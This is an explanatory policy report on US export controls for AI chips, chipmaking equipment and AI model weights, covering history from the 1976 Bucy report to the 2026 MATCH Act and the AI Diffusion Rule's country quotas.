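The 2022 rule applied to chips going to China. By 2023 there were credible press reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS responded by requiring licences for exports to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count. These were countries that the United States already treated as national security or missile technology risks, or had placed under an arms embargo, except for some close partners.

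Officials reviewed licence applications differently depending on where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Suppose a local bank in the United Arab Emirates and a subsidiary there of a Shenzhen firm each order H100s. Both sales need a licence. Officials start from a presumption of approval for the bank and a presumption of denial for the subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in a country under an arms embargo.

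The headquarters test also applied in countries outside the list. If the Shenzhen firm set up a data centre in Germany, an exporter who knew about the parent company needed a licence to supply it, although a German company could buy the same chips without one. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up servers abroad to train their models. But if the German company bought the chips and rented them to the Shenzhen firm, the sale needed no licence, and BIS only asked for comments on what to do about such rentals.

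A headquarters test is harder to evade than a blacklist because it also covers new subsidiaries. But it still depends on what the exporter knows, so a shell company with a local owner on paper can pass. The Chinese military university reportedly got its Intel processors through shell companies.

### Is it right to refuse everyone?

The main argument for broadly denying chips to China is that officials cannot tell which Chinese buyers are civilian. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial technology available to its armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that this policy made it harder to tell which goods were for restricted uses, and so weakened controls that relied on what exporters knew. Nobody proposed to inspect thousands of Chinese data centres as Western engineers had once inspected Soviet computer rooms. CSIS argues that if China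 insists on military-civil fusion, the only realistic way to keep American chips from its military is to stop selling them to anyone in China.

The 2015 ban is good evidence that a list of forbidden buyers does not stop a determined military from obtaining mass-market processors. A ban on a whole country may not do much better, since smugglers can still bring chips in. But it does at least remove the large legal stock of new chips inside China that a military buyer could draw on.

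A commenter on the 2022 rule questioned whether the Chinese military needed such chips, since most of its equipment runs on older ones made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that some weapons do not use the most advanced chips, but said that these chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help to design nuclear and other advanced weapons. Only a fairly small number of laboratories use supercomputers for this purpose, so to justify refusing chips to every Chinese internet company, BIS also has to argue that large AI models will themselves be important in war. It did so in 2023, citing autonomous combat systems, target recognition and cyber attacks among the likely uses. Most of these were forecasts about what AI would be able to do, and the case for the rule depends on how sound those forecasts are.

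Other commenters objected that the rules would harm ordinary trade. They argued that American companies spend part of their Chinese revenue on research, and that China might retaliate. BIS answered that its controls were "focused" and left civil trade alone where possible. The controls do cover a narrow range of products, and the exemption for consumer chips is a real concession, but they don't distinguish between buyers of data-centre chips in China. A hospital that wants H100s to read scans faces the same presumption of denial as a missile designer, and BIS offered the hospital no way to prove that its purpose is harmless.

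The most discussed objection to the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers. Before 2022, Chinese designers of AI chips struggled to find customers because Nvidia's products were better, and they could not improve their own without customers. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market, according to one estimate cited by CSIS. Its position also depended on CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its chips. A company that leaves Nvidia has to solve many hard programming problems that CUDA already handles. A ban gives every Chinese AI company a reason to do this work at the same time, and sends the money Nvidia used to earn to its Chinese rivals.

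CSIS accepts this reasoning but replies that the chip ban was only one part of the policy. The United States also restricted China's access to design software, foreign factories, chipmaking equipment and the parts for that equipment, so that Chinese designers would have customers but nowhere to make competitive chips. BIS similarly told commenters that it had chosen products that China needed and did not make itself, and that it would adjust the controls if that changed.

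So the case for denying China the chips depends heavily on also denying it the means to make them. In September 2023, a month before BIS revised the rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, a more advanced chip than the equipment controls were supposed to allow. Making a phone processor is easier than making large AI chips in quantity, so the phone did not settle whether China could make its own AI chips, but it weakened the assumption that Chinese designers would have nowhere to get advanced chips made.

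Foreign firms might also avoid the foreign direct product rule by no longer using American technology. A commenter asked BIS to narrow the rule for this reason, but BIS refused, saying it would watch for signs of the trend. BIS also planned to propose the chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement so that other governments would adopt them. This was unlikely to succeed because Russia is a member and decisions need every member's consent.

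Another commenter argued that, under a fixed limit, the Chinese government and Chinese companies have more to gain each year from getting around the controls, as chips outside China improve and AI becomes more valuable. The commenter expected them to explore every viable way of doing so. BIS acknowledged the comment but did not say how it would respond to this growing incentive.

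## Controls on chipmaking equipment, from the Soviet Union to China

The argument for denying rivals the means of making chips goes back to a 1976 Pentagon panel led by J. Fred Bucy.

### The Bucy report

The panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. It concluded that officials spent too much effort on products and should concentrate on three things:

- complete sets of design and manufacturing know-how
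- "keystone" equipment, meaning the machines for making, inspecting or testing a product that complete a production line
- products whose sale comes with detailed instruction in using or maintaining them

An engineer can trace a finished chip's circuits by taking it apart, but learns little about the temperatures, gases and timings of the hundreds of steps that produced it. But a buyer who gets the chipmaking machines and learns to run them can make chips for years.

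The panel also ranked ways of transferring know-how, placing ready-to-run factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures near the top, and ordinary product sales near the bottom. It had little trust in buyers' promises about end use, because nobody can inspect what trained engineers do with their knowledge.

Congress wrote the three categories into the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Defense Department to list the critical technologies. The first list, in 1980, was about 700 pages long. Bucy's panel had hoped to control fewer things more strictly, but officials mostly kept the old controls on products and added new ones on know-how.

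### Equipment for Soviet chip factories

The Soviet Union was already collecting the kind of equipment that worried the panel. In April 1982 the CIA estimated that the Soviets had obtained hundreds of Western chipmaking machines, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, over more than ten years. It thought this equipment and the accompanying know-how could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality chips, or half of the country's needs for all chips. The estimate covered what the factories could produce if they ran well, but Soviet factories often ran poorly.

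The best-known supplier was Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman. From 1977 to 1980 his companies in California bought about $10 million of equipment, much of it for making chips, and assured the manufacturers that it would stay in the United States. His companies then shipped it to Europe and on to the Soviet bloc. An expert from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1982 that the purchases matched what a complete, modern chip factory would need.

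A court convicted Bruchhausen of fraud, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 1992. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the judges held that the companies' wish to keep the machines out of Soviet hands was not property he could take by fraud.

In the 1970s many companies made chipmaking equipment, and a single machine was small and cheap enough for a front company to buy without attracting much notice, so Bruchhausen could put together a production line one purchase at a time. This would be much harder today because only a handful of companies make the most advanced machines.

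### Two generations behind

After CoCom ended in 1994, American officials tried to keep Chinese chip manufacturing about two generations behind the best in the world. Each generation of chips had smaller features than the last, and a new one came every two or three years at the time. As the leading factories advanced, officials let China buy the equipment for older generations. This was a habit of the licensing officials more than a written policy.

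GAO, whose auditors had criticised the computer limits, reported in April 2002 that the practice was failing. In 1986 China had been seven to ten years behind the United States in chip manufacturing. By 2001 the gap was two years or less, and China's best commercial factories were only one generation behind.

According to GAO, the United States was the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. If Washington refused a licence, a Chinese factory could often buy a similar machine from Japan or Europe. The licensing agencies had not studied which machines were available elsewhere or the combined effect of the sales they had approved.

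Chinese companies also began to make some of the equipment, including plasma etching machines, which remove material from a wafer to form the circuit pattern. In 2015 the Commerce Department found that one type was available from a Chinese source in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, and it dropped the national security control on that type. The maker was AMEC, which foreign chipmakers later considered as a supplier for their factories in China.

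### The EUV machine and SMIC

Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) gave Washington a much better opportunity, because only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit on a wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, roughly according to this formula:

half-pitch = k × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The older immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so if k is 0.3 they can print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. The first production EUV machines used light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres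 with the same k.

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export it. American officials looked for a way to block the sale under their own law, but American parts made up less than 25 per cent of the machine's value, so the de minimis rule exempted it. They tried to persuade the Dutch government instead, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence when it expired.

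In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List. Officials would presumptively deny licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would review other applications case by case. But factories use most machines for several generations of chips, so few items were unique to the advanced ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved more than nine in ten applications from SMIC's suppliers, granting 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion, according to figures Congress released in 2021. Not all licensed sales take place, but the listing did not cut SMIC off from American equipment.

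### The equipment rules of October 2022

The rule of October 2022 replaced this narrow test with one based on what a factory makes. A supplier needed a licence to send any item under the EAR, even an ordinary spare part, to a Chinese factory if it knew that the factory made chips past one of these lines:

| Type of chip | Purpose | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Carries out calculations | 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or non-planar transistors |
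| DRAM | Holds data while a computer is working | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND | Stores data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |

The thresholds were close to the most advanced chips that Chinese manufacturers could then make, and officials did not intend to change them as the industry advanced. Chipmakers elsewhere had been selling 14-nanometre processors since about 2014.

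For logic chips, "16/14 nanometres" names a generation, not the size of any part. The rule's reference to non-planar transistors makes it harder for a factory to escape the rule by renaming its process. In December 2024 BIS also replaced the DRAM threshold with measures that included memory cell size and the amount of data stored per square millimetre.

The other lines depend on what the supplier knows about the factory, which can be hard to establish. SMIC had an advanced factory next to one for older chips. According to CSIS, an overhead track carried wafers between the two buildings, so they worked as a single factory. A supplier could claim to be equipping the factory for older chips. BIS later told exporters to treat such a physical link as a warning sign.

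The rule also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make chips beyond these limits, even if every machine and part came from outside the United States. Help included delivering equipment, arranging deliveries and servicing machines. For example, if a Japanese company sold a Japanese machine to an advanced factory in Wuhan, it could ship the machine without an American licence, but an American engineer would need one to install it.

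This was the closest the United States had come to putting Bucy's ideas into practice. Within days American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. By then Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own controls.

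### Japanese and Dutch controls

American companies are strong in etching, deposition and inspection equipment, but the most important lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. Unless those countries cooperated, China could keep buying many of the machines it needed, and American companies would lose sales to foreign competitors.

In July 2023, Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing materials, etching and lithography. The rules did not name China, but China was not among the 42 friendly destinations exempted from the strictest procedure.

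The Dutch rules, which took effect in September 2023, required licences for ASML's NXT:2000i immersion machine and newer models, along with some deposition equipment. Officials distinguished the controlled immersion machines from older ones by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns each printed layer with the one below. The Dutch rules covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less.

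A factory can print finer patterns than a single exposure allows by dividing the pattern among several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. CSIS compares it to building up a detailed picture with several stencils. Overlay matters because each exposure must line up closely with the last. SMIC used multi-patterning to make the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's 2023 phone without EUV, as TSMC had done for its early 7-nanometre chips. The extra steps take more machine time and leave more opportunities for defects.

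The American limit was higher, at 2.4 nanometres, so it also covered two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS used the zero de minimis threshold to claim control over shipments of those models to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands began requiring its own licences for them in September 2024, which returned the decision to the Dutch government. In April 2025 it extended its licence requirements to some measuring and inspection equipment.

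The allied rules came almost a year after the American one, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up, and ASML still held licences to deliver some newer machines until the end of 2023. In the first half of 2024, nearly half of ASML's machine sales were to China. Some of those machines were for factories making ordinary chips, but many immersion machines can also be used to make advanced ones.

### The package of December 2024

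The 2022 rule had another gap. According to CSIS, an American toolmaker could not ship a restricted machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory, but it could often supply the same model from a plant overseas as long as no Americans took part, even if the customer was on the Entity List.

In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. A stricter version for 16 organisations, many linked to Huawei, required a licence for even less specialised foreign equipment if one of them was involved. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including toolmakers, chip factories and investment firms.

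The package exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which officials expected to enforce controls of their own. So it mainly took business from American toolmakers' overseas plants, in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. ASML could still sell whatever the Dutch government allowed. The exemption preserved Washington's agreement with its allies but left in place any differences between their rules and its own.

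The ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was part of the same package. BIS set the limit with a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

Memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needed a licence. For example, a stack of HBM2E, a type first sold around 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres. That is about 4.2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, more than twice the limit.

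CSIS argues that controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could be more effective than controlling AI chips. Only three companies made it in quantity. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 per cent of the market, Samsung 38 per cent and Micron 9 per cent. Chinese companies had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on stacks from Samsung. By restricting HBM, officials could therefore slow the production of Chinese AI chips even if SMIC made the processors. But HBM is small and easy to store and ship, so Chinese buyers could stockpile it before the ban and smuggle it afterwards, neither of which is easy with a lithography machine.

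### Foundries and customers they do not know

A Chinese chip designer does not need chipmaking equipment if a foreign factory will make its chips. The foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in October 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made die inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had made chips of the same design for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which it stopped supplying.

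In January 2025 BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The foundry may treat it as an ordinary chip in three cases:

1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because of where it is based and what information it has given.
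2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and similar destinations, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit in the second and third cases rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the silicon by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres has about 9 billion and passes, while an AI chip of 600 square millimetres has about 54 billion and fails. This test is cruder than total processing performance (TPP), since a large chip may have nothing to do with AI. But a foundry can measure the silicon itself, whereas it would have to rely on the designer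 for the chip's speed. Including packaging also catches a designer who orders several small dies and has someone else join them.

The rule still allowed a Chinese company to set up a design firm in a third country and order chips small enough to pass. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the last two options. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in places where AI chips themselves need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster note that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that their remaining options depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based.

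The controls also burden companies in allied countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes concern in South Korea that the US closure of the approved-packager route will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which had used it to process orders from third countries quickly. The stated aim of the closure is to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies.

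### Foreign-owned factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan have large factories in China. The 2022 rule would have required suppliers to apply for a licence to send American equipment to the advanced factories. BIS first gave the companies temporary permission to keep receiving the equipment. In 2023 it widened the Korean companies' "validated end user" status, a standing permission that let approved factories receive American goods without individual licences.

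BIS decided in 2025 to end these privileges. Fortune (2025) reported in September that officials had told TSMC it would lose them for its Nanjing factory, after similar decisions about Samsung and SK Hynix. Reuters' *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who warned that this could open the market to Chinese chipmakers at the Korean companies' expense unless the US government also acted against Chinese memory makers such as YMTC and CXMT.

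The status ended on 31 December 2025, and annual licences replaced it. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* describes the licences as temporary relief for the Korean companies. Cao (2025) reports in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* that TSMC received one for Nanjing, so its suppliers still did not need licences of their own.

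The new licences limit quantities and cover equipment to keep the factories running, but not to expand them or move to more advanced technology. SK Hynix soon disagreed with Washington about what counts as expansion. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company wants to put machines into an empty cleanroom it has already built at its memory factory in Dalian. American officials see this as a possible expansion or upgrade and have held up approval.

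SK Hynix argues that more production in Dalian would help pay for memory factories it plans to build in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The US government wants more chip factories at home and fewer advanced ones in China, and here those two aims conflict.

Annual permission also gives foreign companies a reason to look for suppliers that Washington cannot control. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*, reports that the two companies began testing AMEC's etching equipment about two years earlier for possible use in their Chinese factories. The tests began well before the companies lost their status, so the revocation did not cause them, but it does make AMEC a more attractive supplier. Orders from experienced foreign chipmakers would help AMEC improve its machines.

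### Few sellers and long delays

Chipmaking equipment is easier to control than chips, partly because few companies make it. Five firms dominate the market: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Some steps in chipmaking have only one good supplier, and a factory that lacks one essential machine may be unable to use the others.

The machines are also few and hard to hide. In 2025 ASML sold 48 EUV systems and 279 of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) systems, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). An EUV machine fills about 40 freight containers and needs ASML's engineers to assemble it. A smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase, but could hardly move and install an EUV machine without ASML finding out.

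Finally, the buyer depends on the seller long after delivery. The machines need spare parts, software updates and frequent adjustment, much of it done by the manufacturer's staff. Officials can use this dependence to put pressure on a factory that bought its equipment years ago, whereas a data centre can usually keep its AI chips running with little help from Nvidia.

Although few firms sell chipmaking equipment, China still buys a lot of it. A US House committee found in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had spent $38 billion on equipment from the five leading firms in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal. Many were for factories making older chips, and the rules did not cover every machine an advanced factory needs. The equipment makers also have good reason to sell whatever the rules allow, since China provided almost two-fifths of their combined revenue.

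The controls take effect slowly for related reasons. A ban on new machines leaves the installed ones working, and advance warning lets buyers stockpile. Engineers can also get more out of old machines, as SMIC did with multi-patterning. Because a factory takes years to build and bring up to full production, a chipmaker that cannot buy a machine this year may not lose output until several years later. In the meantime, Chinese toolmakers have a guaranteed market in which to develop replacements. If they succeed before the shortage becomes serious, the controls will only have delayed China's chipmakers.

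### Parts, servicing and the MATCH Act

In 2026 the Commerce Department and Congress both tried to close some of the remaining gaps. In April the department wrote to several equipment makers, telling them to stop certain shipments to two factories belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Officials believed the factories might make some of China's most advanced chips. These "is-informed" letters let the department impose a licence requirement on individual companies without the long process of writing a rule.

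The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reports that the letters covered materials as well as machines, and that one of the factories was probably still under construction. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the letters but said they would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong might also find foreign or Chinese replacements.

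A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, goes much further. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). As drafted for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. Within 60 days, officials list the equipment and parts that China and other "countries of concern" cannot produce in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The list must include every immersion lithography machine, whatever its overlay, and certain etching and deposition tools.
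2. American diplomats ask allied governments to keep this equipment out of China altogether, and to refuse all supplies and servicing to advanced Chinese factories.
3. After 150 days, officials either certify that the allies have done so or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. For the allies they name, officials extend American law to the equipment, stop American parts from going into it, or do both.

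The last step could be powerful because ASML gets the light sources for its machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. The US government could prohibit the use of those light sources in machines for China without claiming control over the whole machine.

The draft bill also applies to all of China instead of to particular factories. Suppliers now have to find out what a factory makes, but under the bill they would only have to know that the machine was going to China, which is much easier to check and harder to evade. However, factories making chips for cars and washing machines would also lose access to new immersion machines.

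The draft defines servicing broadly to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance, in person or over a network. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If so, ending servicing would remove one of the main reasons equipment controls work slowly.

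The prediction is hard to test, because nobody has withdrawn service from so many machines at once. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post critical of the bill, estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are in operation in China. If ASML stopped servicing them, Chinese engineers would have enough machines to dismantle some for spare parts, and a strong reason to learn to do the repairs themselves. Output and accuracy would probably fall at first, but it is less clear whether the losses would be permanent.

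The draft also gives Chinese buyers up to eight months to stock up before the United States acts alone. It requires officials who want the extension to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the principle. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to a Chinese state media article (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). In April, China's State Council had issued regulations that allow it to retaliate against such foreign laws.

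The research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales, compared with total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, but thought that ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers. Dutch cooperation matters to Washington because the Netherlands has enforced the ban on EUV, the most successful equipment control so far, under its own law. If the bill makes the Dutch government feel coerced, it may do only the minimum in future. The bill would also give European toolmakers more reason to replace American parts.

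By December the bill's supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released on 8 December contains a softer version. According to McGuire, this version would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now export to China. 홍 (2026), in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, reports that existing Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China would be exempt. On 9 December, with a House vote possible that week, the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to lobby against the bill.

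## The AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide quotas for AI chips

Before 2025 most countries could buy any quantity of American AI chips without a licence. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule that rationed AI computing power worldwide. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country and limited how much computing power most countries could receive.

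Earlier chip controls were based on the assumption that even a few advanced chips could help a hostile army or intelligence service. The Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips in countries that officials did not consider hostile, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. The 1995 rules had also sorted countries into tiers by risk, but they limited the speed of single machines, and buyers could get around the limits by linking several machines together. The new quotas counted the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips a country received under licence.

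### Three groups of countries

| Group | Members | Treatment of powerful AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt allies | 18, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that sign a certificate |
| Middle group | About 120, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Licences up to a national quota, with other routes for small orders and approved operators |
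| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The figure of about 120 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

The exemption for allies depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located, so a Brazilian company's data centre in Germany did not qualify. In the certificate, a buyer promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or to rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule's separate control on AI models.

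### The quotas in chips

Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The rule gave no equivalent number of chips, but an H100 scores 15,824, so the quota comes to 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 50,000 H100s. The other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
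| National quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National quota after security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A chip twice as fast as the H100 would use up the quota twice as quickly. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its quota, then apply a policy of denial. Chips that broke or left the country would no longer count toward the quota. A government could get up to double the quota by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

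Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's quota for sales it had not yet made.

The exception for small orders let a university or hospital buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national quota. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to report the sale and ship the chips without using a distributor. Subsidiaries shared their parent company's allowance. But a smuggler could have set up several companies with different owners on paper and claimed an allowance for each.

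### Approved data centre operators

Data centre operators could avoid the national quotas by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had checked in advance. Companies based in the United States or an exempt ally could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group. In return, they had to keep most of their AI computing power in trusted countries:

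- No more than 25 per cent of it could be outside the United States and the exempt allies.
- No more than 7 per cent could be in any one country outside that group.
- American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India.

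Companies from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Each approved company had its own quota, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these quotas to lag about twelve months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for approved operators did not count towards the national quota. A country could therefore receive more than its quota of 50,000 chips. The American company alone could put 70,000 in India, and a second cloud company could have added another 70,000. The quota mainly limited local companies without approved status, which had to share it.

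Approval came with conditions much like those in the security safeguard plans of the 1990s. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the regulation in an archive of AI laws, lists server rooms without windows, background checks on staff, yearly outside audits and a count of chips twice a year. Operators with national status also had to give BIS a list of their customers. To get that status, they had to explain how they would show that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers, because a signal takes longer to reach a chip that is far away.

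### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on AI models. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful answers. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training and can more easily remove its safeguards. Weights are easy to copy, so BIS saw little hope of recovering them once stolen.

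BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. If the recipient was based outside the United States and the exempt allies, BIS would presume denial. Companies based in the United States or an exempt ally could store their weights in middle-group countries without a licence if the data centre met security standards.

The control also covered weights produced in other countries if the developer had used AI chips under American jurisdiction. An Indian company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to Singapore.

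A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its theoretical 16-bit speed would take about 58 days to do 10²⁶ operations. A country that put its whole quota into one data centre could therefore have trained a model at the limit in about two months, although many buyers would probably have shared the quota. A company with only the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exception would have needed almost five years.

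BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with fewer operations were already available from foreign suppliers and stored around the world. Officials expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security. They treated the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, though they said they would consider better measures.

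The rule exempted published model weights, since licensing cannot restrict access to what anyone can download. It also exempted any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, so the effective threshold would rise as published models improved.

### Capable models below the threshold

By December 2026 the threshold looked too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The export rule also counted those stages, so the figure can be compared with its threshold.

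Even if BIS had still been enforcing the control, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models to a company in the middle group without the new licence. The control might still have covered the largest models. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that McCandlish's statement does not rule out some Claude models being above the threshold.

BIS had based its proxy on a consensus that more computation produces a better model if the model's design stays the same. But designs and training methods improved, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, IT之家 reports. He warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and says Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He was discussing the regulation of large AI developers, but the measure has the same weakness when applied to exports. He also expects the lower threshold to affect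 Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

The Diffusion Rule could adjust for better published models by exempting more unpublished ones, but it had no automatic way to lower its threshold when developers learned to do more with less computation. The MTOPS limits of the 1990s had the opposite problem, becoming too low as ordinary computers got faster. One alternative to counting operations is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), finds this measure useful for research, but it does not reflect the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

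Better algorithms would also have weakened the chip quotas, because a country could train a more capable model with the same 50,000 H100s. But the quotas would probably have lost less of their effect than the weight control, because companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research.

### Arguments over the quotas

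BIS's first argument for a worldwide licence requirement concerned diversion. Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The requirement would let officials examine such sales before the chips left and record who owned large numbers of them.

This argument is stronger for some countries than for others. In November 2026 the Trump administration, which had rejected the quotas, imposed licence requirements on five middle-group countries because of the risk of diversion. That decision supports BIS's concern about those countries, but it does little to justify limiting sales to Switzerland or Poland.

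BIS also wanted to influence where companies built the largest data centres. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the rule was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Customers elsewhere could still use advanced models over the internet. In BIS's view, this would spread the benefits of AI while keeping the chips and model weights where they were harder to steal. It also meant that a government that wanted its own AI industry would depend on foreign companies for the most powerful computers.

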